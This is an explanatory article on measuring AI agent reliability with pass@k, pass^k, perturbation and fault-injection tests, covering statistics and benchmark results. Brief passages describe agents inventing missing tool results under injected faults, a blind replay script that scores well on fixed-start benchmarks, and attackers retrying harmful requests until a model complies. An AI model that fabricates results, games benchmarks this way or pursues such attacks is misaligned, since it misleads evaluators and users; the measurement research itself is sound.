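# Measuring the reliability of AI agents with repeated runs and perturbation tests, and what these leave unmeasured

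## What pass@k, pass^k and perturbation tests are

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in repeated steps to complete a task. It may look up an order, issue a refund, edit a file or search the web, and it reads the result of each action before choosing the next. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, any memory and the loop of steps. Researchers mostly test the reliability of agents in two ways. They run the same task several times and count the successes, usually scoring them with pass@k and pass^k (read "pass hat k"). Or they run a perturbation test, in which they slightly change the task's wording, the tools or the environment and measure how much the success rate falls.

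Repeating runs is worthwhile because an agent can complete a task once and fail it an hour later with nothing changed. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, but runs can still differ when that randomness is set to zero. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set it to zero for every model that allowed it, and they attribute the remaining variation to causes such as floating-point rounding and the load on the provider's servers.

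### One customer-service task, from start to grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, built from conversations between customers and a company's support agent. In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has the store's written policy and tools that read or change a database of customers, products and orders. It talks to the customer, finds the order, checks the policy and calls the tool that records the return. One attempt, from first message to last, is a run (also called a trial, episode or rollout). The transcript is the full record of the run's messages, tool calls and results.

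When the conversation ends, a program called the grader compares the database with the correct final version. The run passes if they match. It fails if, for example, the agent recorded the wrong item, or promised a return and never entered it. In other tests, the grader is another language model or a person. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, similarly explains that an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. It also notes that a test of an agent always tests the model and the scaffold together, so the score applies to the combination.

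A grader can misjudge an agent's run if the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

### Three ways to count successes

Pass@1 is the chance that a single run of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. All three are equal when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

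To estimate them for one task, run the agent n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction in the pass@k formula is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run failed, and the fraction in the pass^k formula is the share in which every run succeeded. The benchmark's pass@k or pass^k score is the average of that metric over its tasks.

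Suppose the agent handles the water-bottle return ten times and succeeds in eight, and take k = 3. Ten runs contain 120 different sets of three. Two failures cannot fill a set of three, so C(2, 3) is 0 and pass@3 is 1 − 0/120 = 1. The eight successes form 56 sets of three, so pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.47. Other counts out of ten behave like this:

| Successes in 10 runs | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
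|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The 1.00 for eight successes in ten runs is only an estimate. An agent with a true success rate of 80% still fails three times in a row about 0.8% of the time.

Counting sets of k runs gives an unbiased estimate of pass^k as long as the runs are independent, because every set then has the same chance that all k runs succeed. The shortcut of raising the observed rate to the power k, which here gives 0.8³, or 0.51, is biased in the agent's favour, because the cube of a noisy rate is on average higher than the cube of the true rate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that the matching shortcut for pass@k is also biased.

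A benchmark's overall pass@1 is an average over tasks, so pass^k can't be calculated from it. If one agent always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, and a second succeeds 60% of the time on every task, both have a pass@1 of 60%. But the first has a pass^3 of 60% and the second about 22%, while their pass@3 scores are 60% and 94%. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the first kind of agent for deployment, because its owner can identify the four tasks it fails and avoid using it for them.

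They score this property separately as consistency, meaning how similar the results of repeated runs are. For a task with observed success rate p, their formula is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Our example of eight successes out of ten scores 0.36. An agent that fails every run therefore has perfect consistency, but its pass^k is 0.

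### Why there are two measures

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used it to test Codex, a model that wrote short Python functions, on 164 hand-written problems. Each problem had about eight unit tests, which are small programs that check a function's output. They credit the measure to Kulal and colleagues (2019), but added the estimator above, which they computed from 200 samples per problem because using only k samples gave too noisy a figure. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

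Counting the best of 100 samples is fair when something can identify the best one, as unit tests can for code. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems when the unit tests picked the sample, but 44.5% when the researchers picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per word fragment. So pass@k measures how well a model performs when combined with a good checker. Chen and colleagues also found that more randomness in sampling improved pass@k at large k, since varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. The same variety would tend to lower pass^k.

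A shop cannot let an agent process a return three times and keep the best attempt. The shop has no answer key to check a live customer's return against, and a bad attempt may already have changed the order. Every customer needs a correct result, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure whether an agent succeeds every time. Anthropic's guide likewise recommends pass^k where users expect an agent to work every time, and pass@k for tools where one success is enough. In its example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

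The names pass@k and pass^k differ by one character and sometimes get mixed up. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) reports 96.9% as pass@1 in its abstract and the same figure, 96.88%, as pass^2 in a plot. The unperturbed tasks had 160 runs, in 80 pairs. Since 155 successes in 160 runs gives 96.88% and no whole number of pairs out of 80 does, pass@1 must be the right label. A mix-up would matter far more at larger k. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass@8 above 99.9% and a pass^8 of about 10%, so a reader who sees "pass@8" in a reliability paper needs to check how the paper defines it.

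### Perturbation and fault injection

A perturbation is a controlled change to the instructions, context, tools or environment that leaves the goal achievable. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer writes "end my plan" instead of the original task's "cancel my subscription". A competent agent should do the same thing in both cases. In fault injection, the tester makes tools fail on purpose. A search tool might return a "service unavailable" error halfway through a task, and the tester watches whether the agent tries again, looks elsewhere, gives up or invents the missing result.

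Robustness is the share of its ordinary success rate that an agent keeps under perturbation. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate under perturbation by the ordinary one and cap the result at 1, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% has a robustness of 0.75. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) would report the same fall as a relative loss of 25%. Dividing by the ordinary rate keeps a weak agent from looking robust merely because its success rate had little room to fall.

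The goal must stay achievable after the task is altered, or the test measures only the damage the tester did. Gupta requires the original and altered tasks to have the same correct final state, whatever route the agent takes. Xu and colleagues use a separate language model to check that only the intended part of each task changed, that the goal is the same, that some path to success remains, and that the task still runs. Where they delete information the agent needs, a simulated user supplies it if asked.

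Three frameworks published in 2026 put such tests into practice. Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* treats reliability as a surface, R(k, ε, λ), which gives an agent's pass^k at each strength of perturbation (ε) and each rate of injected faults (λ). The Princeton framework of Rabanser and colleagues has twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how severe the harm is). *AgentPerturb* alters one of four inputs at a time (the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the description of the tools) by removing something, adding something irrelevant or inserting an error. An earlier survey, *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), describes reliability as success in all k attempts together with resistance to altered inputs.

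### The design they share

Gupta describes the design most explicitly. A task consists of a description, an initial state, a set of tools and a verifier, which returns 0 or 1 based on the initial and final states. The agent's actions affect the score only through the final state. Each run begins from the same initial state, just as every τ-bench run of the Mei Davis task begins with the same instructions and database. Nothing the agent did or learned in one run carries over to the next, and the formulas for pass@k and pass^k treat the runs as separate draws.

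The runs are also short. Yao and colleagues stop an agent after 30 actions. Rabanser and colleagues allow five minutes for a τ-bench task and ten for one from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and working with files. In Gupta's four domains, agents needed an average of two to about five tool calls when no faults occurred. Xu and colleagues allow the most time, 30 minutes, for professional tasks in banking, consulting and law.

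Some details depart from this pattern. The banking, consulting and law tasks earn partial credit, so their score is a fraction rather than pass or fail. Rabanser and colleagues also compare the order of actions between runs and use a language model to check transcripts for broken rules. The number of runs also varies, with five in the Princeton framework, two in *ReliabilityBench*, and one per condition in *AgentPerturb*. *AgentPerturb* therefore measures robustness but cannot measure consistency.

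### What engineers mean by reliability

Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *reliability* (2014) as an item's ability to do its required job under stated conditions for a stated time. As a quantity, reliability is R(t₁, t₂), the probability that the item performs as required from time t₁ to time t₂. A draft entry for the same term adds "without failure" and allows the interval to be in calendar time, operating cycles or distance, provided that the units are clear.

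Pass^k partly fits the engineering definition of reliability. If each run counts as an operating cycle, pass^k is the probability that an agent completes k cycles without failure when it is reset to its starting condition and given the same task before each one. The engineering definition also assumes that the item is in working order when the interval begins, but wear and earlier faults then carry forward through the interval. In the agent tests, the reset wipes the database, the conversation and any damage from the previous run. Two agents with the same pass^8 could therefore differ widely in how long they can work unattended.

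Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the classical definition needs a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and bounded operating conditions, none of which agents have at present. An agent can reach the right result by unsafe means, it may meet web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance, and the software around it keeps changing. The researchers offer their metrics as a working substitute and note that software reliability engineering also began by counting defects, before it had a theory.

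This argument seems stronger for a general assistant than for the agent that served Mei Davis. A shop has logs of past requests, a written policy and a fixed list of tools, so it largely knows what mix of requests its agent will face and under what conditions. Even then, the tests give a pass rate over fresh runs rather than a failure rate over time, such as aviation's target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

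## What the statistics can and cannot show

### Variation between tasks and variation between runs

Agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass^k scores as k grows, because pass^k also depends on how their successes are distributed across tasks. If agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while agent B always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, A's pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, and B's is 0.80.

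If runs are independent and p is the agent's true success rate on a task, the benchmark's pass^k is the average of pᵏ over its tasks. As k grows, pᵏ shrinks towards zero wherever p is below 1, so pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the agent never fails, while pass@k approaches the share that it can solve at all. At moderate k, pass^k alone is ambiguous. A pass^8 of 0.40 fits an agent that always solves 40% of tasks and never solves the others, or one that succeeds 89% of the time on every task. Publishing pass@1 as well would distinguish them, because it is 0.40 for the first agent and 0.89 for the second.

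Publishing results for each task is better still. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as consistently solved only if every run succeeds. To compare two settings of an agent, it applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that were consistently solved under one setting but not the other.

The split between tasks and runs also decides how far to trust a score. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out the uncertainty of a mean success rate from M tasks with N runs each:

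variance of the mean = τ²/M + q/(NM)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of one pass-or-fail result. On a single task, the average of N runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. Averaging over M tasks divides this by M, which gives the term with q. The other term arises because the benchmark includes only a sample of the possible tasks, so extra runs don't reduce it.

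In a simulated example, 20 tasks have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each task gets 20 runs. The mean success rate is 0.48 with a standard error of 0.073, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would give a standard error of 0.025 and an interval from 0.43 to 0.53. Even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would leave a standard error of about 0.071.

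The effect is large at the size of real agent tests. With the 26 airline tasks and five runs per task that Rabanser and colleagues used, Agent A's score would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and Agent B's would have a standard error of 7.8 points. Agent B's is larger because all of its variation lies between tasks, so running each task a thousand times would not reduce it.

Someone who cares only about those 26 tasks can ignore the τ² term and make the score as precise as they like by adding runs, but a shop that wants to know how the agent will do on next month's requests has to include the term. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the requests that matter. Benchmark authors usually choose tasks by hand, and as Milletarì and Kundu point out, adding runs cannot correct an unrepresentative choice.

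They apply the framework to Qwen-3.8-27b, an open model, before and after reinforcement fine-tuning (further training that rewards successful runs), on about 500 business tasks. In banking support, the mean success rate rose from 0.48 to 0.62. Of the 104 banking tasks, 69 improved, 28 got worse and 7 stayed the same. Across all the tasks, the two versions were statistically indistinguishable on pass@5 and pass@20, while the pass^k estimates rose. The training therefore seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without enabling it to solve many new ones, and none of the three measures alone would have been enough to show this.

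If an agent succeeds in every one of a small number of runs of a task, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as though its true success rate were certainly 100%. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the Wilson interval, which still shows uncertainty in such cases. For five successes in five runs, it extends from 57% to 100%.

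### Runs that fail together

These formulas assume that runs of the same task are independent, meaning that once the success rate is known, one result does not help predict the next. But real runs may share a model version, a prompt template, a busy server or a broken tool. If a shared condition sets the success rate p for a whole batch of runs, and the runs are independent given that condition, the chance that all k succeed is E[pᵏ], the average of pᵏ over the possible conditions.

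For k = 2, the definition of variance gives E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p), so the probability of two successes exceeds the square of the average success rate by the variance of p. For larger k, Jensen's inequality shows that E[pᵏ] is at least (E[p])ᵏ. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states this result for agents and also states that shared conditions lower pass@k. Both inequalities become equalities only if p never varies.

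Consider an agent that fails every run on one day in ten and succeeds in every run on the other nine. Compare it with an agent that fails 10% of runs at random, and give each of them 1,000 requests a day:

| | Failures at random | All failures on one day in ten |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^8, all runs on one day | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| pass@8, all runs on one day | above 0.9999 | 0.90 |
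| Average failures per day | 100 | 100 |
| Usual range of failures per day | about 70 to 130 | 0 or 1,000 |

Clustering improves pass^8 because eight failures that fall together spoil only one set of eight runs, whereas eight scattered failures can spoil eight sets. For most operators, the clustered agent is worse. On a bad day, neither retrying nor running a second copy of the agent helps, and staff who can correct 130 cases by hand cannot correct 1,000. Its one advantage is that a total failure is easy to notice, so an operator who checks results every hour and can switch the agent off might prefer it.

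The pass^8 of this agent also depends on the test schedule. If a tester does all eight runs in one afternoon, the agent has a 90% chance of passing all eight and a 10% chance of failing all eight. If the tester does one run a day for eight days, and bad days occur at random, the chance of passing all eight is 43%. A pass^k figure is hard to interpret without knowing when the runs took place.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the inequality as a diagnostic. Its method sorts the steps in an agent's transcripts into states such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and counts how often each state leads to each other state, to success or to failure. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current state. The chain gives R, the probability that a run eventually succeeds. If runs are independent draws from one such chain, pass^k equals Rᵏ, so a measured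 pass^k well above Rᵏ suggests that something common to the runs affects their outcomes. For the agent with one bad day in ten, pass^8 is 0.90 and R⁸ is 0.43, a gap of 0.47.

The diagnostic can show a gap even when runs are independent, because task difficulty is also a shared condition, which the paper lists alongside prompt templates and caches. Agent B from the start of this section has independent runs and a gap of 0.63. Detecting dependence between runs therefore requires looking at a single task. But for a single task and a single batch of runs, the standard estimate of pass^k can never exceed the observed success rate raised to the power k, so no positive gap can appear. The test works only if someone repeats the task in several batches, say on different days, and compares the share of batches in which every run succeeds with the share predicted from the overall success rate.

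The paper's evidence is also limited to simulation. Its checks on whether a chain fits the data did well there, although one of the two missed every case in which the simulated agent's next step depended on the previous two states. The other check caught all of these cases. The paper leaves raw τ-bench transcripts to future work.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) used real model output to test whether agents fail independently. In their main experiment, pairs of agents handled 18,000 retail and financial tasks, and ordinary code graded the results. When both agents ran on the same model, one failed 39% of tasks and the other 37%. Independent agents with those rates would both fail about 15% of tasks. These two agents both failed 36%, and when at least one failed, both did 90% of the time.

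In that experiment the first agent handed its work to the second, so errors could spread. The overlap was still about 83% in another arrangement where the agents never saw each other's work. When the second agent in the handoff used a different company's model, the overlap was 79%. Much of the overlap therefore probably comes from variation between tasks, since some are hard for every model, but sharing a model clearly adds to it.

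Bhardwaj and colleagues also checked for dependence over time by measuring, for 19 combinations of agent and test condition, how well a failure predicted failures up to ten runs later. They summarised the results as a design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance of an average. The largest was about 1.15. At that value, 1,150 runs provide as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and confidence intervals should be about 7% wider.

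This is good evidence against short bursts of failure, such as a server fault that spoils a few neighbouring runs, but weak evidence about slower changes. A correlation of only 0.007 between runs would add 0.14 to the design effect over ten places, but if it persisted over 500 places in a series of 6,000, the design effect would be nearly 8. The whole campaign also took only about four hours on one day, as the paper acknowledges. An agent with one bad day in ten would have passed the test, because its results do not vary within a day. Outage and incident records would be needed to show whether deployed agents have such days.

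### Eight users in a row

People often explain pass^8 as the chance that an agent serves eight users in a row well. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a PayPal framework that tests agents against simulated customers with different personalities. It gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and so has a pass^8 of 2.2%, which the paper describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience.

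The same ten runs can be reported as a pass^8 of 2.2% or 16.8%, depending on how the chance of eight successes in a row is estimated. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of the ten runs. Ten runs contain 45 different sets of eight, and only one of those sets leaves out both failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, Schmid's guide for practitioners, instead uses the shortcut of raising the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

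Counting sets avoids the shortcut's bias, but with so few runs that is of little use. Suppose the agent's true success rate is exactly 80%, so that its true pass^8 is 0.17. Ten runs would then give these estimates:

| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this count | Counting sets of eight | Observed rate to the eighth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 27% | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 30% | 0.02 | 0.17 |
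| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0.00 | 0.06 or less |

Ten runs are too few to measure pass^8, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of eight runs. Suppose the true value is 0.17. Over many repetitions of a ten-run test, the share of eight-run sets in which every run succeeded averages 0.17, while the observed success rate raised to the eighth power averages 0.29. Both estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is larger than the true value. The 95% Wilson interval for 8 successes in 10 runs extends from 49% to 94%, and raising its ends to the eighth power gives a range for pass^8 of 0.3% to 63%.

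The measure remains unstable even with more runs. Agarwal and colleagues reran a refund-eligibility task 16 times with each of four simulated personalities and reported pass^8 values from 0.23 to 0.50. Those two values correspond to 14 and 15 successes out of 16, so a difference of one successful run accounts for the whole range.

Interpreting pass^8 in terms of users has a more basic problem, which better estimates would not fix. Pass^8 describes eight attempts at the same task, but eight real users mostly bring different tasks. If each user's task is drawn at random from the mix and the runs are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is pass@1 to the eighth power. That is 0.17 for both agents A and B, although B's pass^8 is 0.80. Agent B always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, so a series of users with varied tasks soon includes someone whose task it cannot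 do.

For a stream of varied requests, pass@1 is enough to estimate an agent's reliability, provided that the benchmark's mix of tasks matches the real one. Pass^k is useful when an agent must repeat one particular job, such as preparing the same report every night. It estimates how likely the agent is to do that job k times in a row without a mistake.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so after n runs without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs if one of them fails. An agent with a failure rate just under 0.1% would still fail about 1,000 times in a million runs.

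Agent tests repeat each task far fewer times than this. The Princeton framework uses five runs, and five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, since the approximation 3/n works poorly for so few runs.) Showing by testing alone that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without a failure.

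A tester can reach 3,000 runs by pooling many tasks, but variation between tasks then matters again. If an agent always fails on 1% of the requests it will meet in use and succeeds on the rest, a test of 150 tasks with 20 runs each has a 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%, chance of including no task that the agent fails. In that case all 3,000 runs succeed, and the tester reports a failure rate below 0.1% when the true rate is 1%. With 3,000 different tasks run once each, the chance of missing the problem would be negligible. New tasks are therefore more useful than repeated runs for bounding an overall failure rate.

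*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures in deployment by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. This estimate is correct even if failures cluster, because expected values add whether or not the failures are independent, but it doesn't show how likely a day with 1,000 failures is. It also depends heavily on what counts as a failure, and the paper recalculates it under three definitions: harmful output only, harmful output plus any failure to refuse, and both plus gibberish.

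Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that behaviour nobody saw in development is likely to become prominent at the scale on which people now use these models. If so, a test with no failures shows mainly that failures are not common. How reassuring that is depends on how severe the failures would be. The rule of three gives the same bound whether the failure is a misfiled return or a deleted customer database, but a thousand misfiled returns in a million would be a nuisance for a shop, while a thousand deleted databases would be a disaster.

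### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The rule of three uses only the fact that no failure occurred. A tester who can also measure how close each case came to failing may be able to estimate from a small sample how fast the risk grows with scale.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, do this for single replies from a language model. For each query, they estimate the probability p, however small, that one sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that in the upper tail the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in the sample. To forecast the riskiest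 query among 100,000, they extend the line to the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed.

The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low, making the deployment look safer than it was, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

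A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful if the alternative is knowing nothing, but 1,000 predicted failures could still turn out to be 100 or 10,000. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, that the sample is large enough for its ten riskiest queries to lie on the straight part of the curve, and that users do not adapt their requests to what works. Jones and colleagues acknowledge all three assumptions. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because simulating billions of queries would cost too much.

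The method takes much more computation for agents. In most of the experiments, the researchers read the probability of a particular reply directly from the model in one calculation that took little compute. No such calculation exists for an agent's run, whose outcome depends on tools and on other people's replies. In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated this probability by sampling at least 100 replies per query. Doing the same for 1,000 agent tasks would take at least 100,000 runs, more than trying 90,000 tasks once each. The method would save runs only for much larger deployments, or if testers could quickly drop the tasks that look safe, as the study suggests.

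Other researchers try to make rare events occur more often in the sample. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause partly written outputs and give more of the sampling budget to those that seem to be heading towards the failure. They use the model's internal activity as the guide and track each output's statistical weight, so the final estimate still applies to the original model. A good guide is hard to find. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that the perfect guide would be the probability of eventually reaching the failure from each point, but at the starting point that probability is the number to be estimated.

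Branching an agent's run in this way also requires copying the state of the database and tools partway through. AgentWorld shows that this is feasible in its simulated apps, where it continues eight times from each saved point.

Extrapolating pass@k and pass^k to large k runs into a similar limit. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) predicts pass@k for k up to 10,000 from 1 to 100 samples per problem. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues pool information across tasks in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, so that each task needs fewer samples. At large k, pass@k depends mostly on the tasks with a very small chance of success, while pass^k depends on those with a very small chance of failure. A few runs cannot distinguish a very small chance of failure from a moderate one. For example, five successes in five runs are consistent with a success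 rate of 90%, which gives a pass^100 of 0.00003, and with a rate of 99.9%, which gives 0.90. Pooling helps, but when every run of a task succeeds, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution of success rates across tasks.

### A recording that scores pass@k

D'Oro and colleagues at Meta show that an agent can also do well in repeated runs without looking at what it is doing. They study computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. Many benchmarks for such agents start each task from exactly the same screen and data. The researchers recorded a leading model's actions in successful runs and wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats the clicks and keystrokes without observing the screen.

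| Benchmark | Original model | Blind replay script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and MobileWorld start each task from a fixed state. DigiWorld, the researchers' own benchmark, varies the stored data, visual theme and opening screen, so that recorded clicks land in the wrong places when replayed.

If an agent's success rate on a task is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state, a script that replays a recorded success will succeed again. The script's expected success rate, averaged over tasks, therefore equals the original agent's pass@k, which approaches 100% as k grows if the agent has some chance of success on every task.

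In a deterministic environment, a script that replays recorded actions either always completes a task or always fails it, so its pass^k equals its pass@1 for every k. It therefore gets a perfect score for consistency and would look exceptionally reliable by these measures. Repeated runs from one fixed start measure how steadily an agent handles that start. The result on DigiWorld shows that this may imply little about how the agent handles a slightly different one.

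D'Oro and colleagues conclude that pass@k is the wrong measure for computer use, where a failed attempt changes the state of the application and the user needs the first attempt to work. They accept it only if failed attempts leave the problem unchanged and someone can pick out a successful attempt afterwards. Programs with good tests meet both conditions, as do mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A computer-use agent could also meet them if it worked on disposable copies of the system and a reliable checker approved one copy before its changes became permanent.

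Pass@k is also the natural measure of an attacker's success, because the attacker can discard every refusal and needs only one reply that works. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* applies its forecasts to AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, where k is the number of times an attacker tries. The same data also give the defender's pass^k, the chance that the model refuses all k attempts, which equals 1 minus the attacker's pass@k.

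## What experiments with repeated runs found

### τ-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues published the first pass^k results with τ-bench in 2024. They tested twelve models on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4 playing the customer. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They set it to 0 for the agent and 1 for the customer, so the customer could word the same request differently in each run. The best agent, built on GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of retail runs and 35.2% of airline runs. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

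If GPT-4o's chance of success had been 61% on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The measured figure was much closer to 25%, so the agent must have solved a sizeable minority of the tasks nearly every time and many of the others only some of the time.

Some of the variation came from the customer. If the customer mentions an important preference early in one run and late in another, the agent may act differently, so pass^8 in τ-bench reflects both the agent's own inconsistency and its sensitivity to how people talk. Yao and colleagues also read the 40 failures from one pass through the retail tasks and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. In just over half of the other 36, the agent entered a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision under the store's policy,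 and in the rest it finished only part of the request.

Two years later, the original tasks are no longer very hard for the best models. Sierra, the company that made τ-bench, reports that the best text agents score about 85% on them. Scores for voice agents on the same tasks rose from 30% to 67% in about eight months. τ²-bench added telecom support tasks, in which the customer also has to take some of the steps. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists a top score of 99.1% on these tasks.

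τ³-bench added a much harder banking domain. The agent has to search 698 documents about products and internal procedures, and an average task requires information from about 19 of them and between nine and ten tool calls. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* gives both the average success rate and pass^4 for the best model at the launch in March 2026 and for the leader a few months later:

| Best model | pass@1 | pass^4 |
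|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, at launch | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, a few months later | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Pass@1 rose by 11.9 points and pass^4 by 11.3, so most of the additional successes were repeatable. Some of the gain may have come from the test setup rather than the newer model, because the later tests used one standard set of search tools and the maximum reasoning effort. By 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%, and two other models were within a point of it. These scores are averages, so they don't show how many tasks the models solve every time. Sierra found that some lower-scoring models were much more consistent across repeated runs than models with higher scores.

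### How much a score moves when nothing changes

Most papers on agents report an average score from a single run of each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much this score varies when the same agent repeats the tasks. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which agents fix reported problems in open-source software projects and the fixes are graded with the projects' unit tests. They tested three open models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in total.

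Within each configuration, the best of the ten scores exceeded the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in a scaffold called R2E-Gym, for example, averaged 23.9%, with scores ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. Setting the temperature to 0 left the spread unchanged or increased it for every pairing of model and scaffold. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the early difference grew into a different approach to the problem.

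The range over ten runs overstates the problem for someone comparing two published scores, because it uses only the two most extreme runs. The standard deviations, which were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, are a better guide. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two scores from the same agent differ by about 1.7 points on average. If a developer tests an old agent once and an equally good new one once, the new one will score at least 2 points higher about 17% of the time and at least 3 points higher about 8% of the time. A gain of 2 to 3 points from single runs is therefore weak evidence of improvement. It is even weaker if the developer tried several changes, because the best of ten changes that do nothing will, on average, score about 2.3 points above the agent's true rate.

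Running each agent five times reduces the chance of a false gain of 2 points or more to less than 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about nine runs of each agent. Detecting a 3-point gain takes about four. Extra runs cannot show whether the gain would carry over to other tasks.

The models in this experiment averaged between 16% and 64%, while Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, lists a top score of 95.0% on the same benchmark in June 2026. At that level, the standard deviation from rerunning 500 tasks can't exceed about 1 point, because few tasks are likely to pass in one run and fail in another. But the remaining possible gains are also small, so single runs are still a poor way to rank the leading agents.

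Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated pass@5 and pass^5 from the same runs:

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

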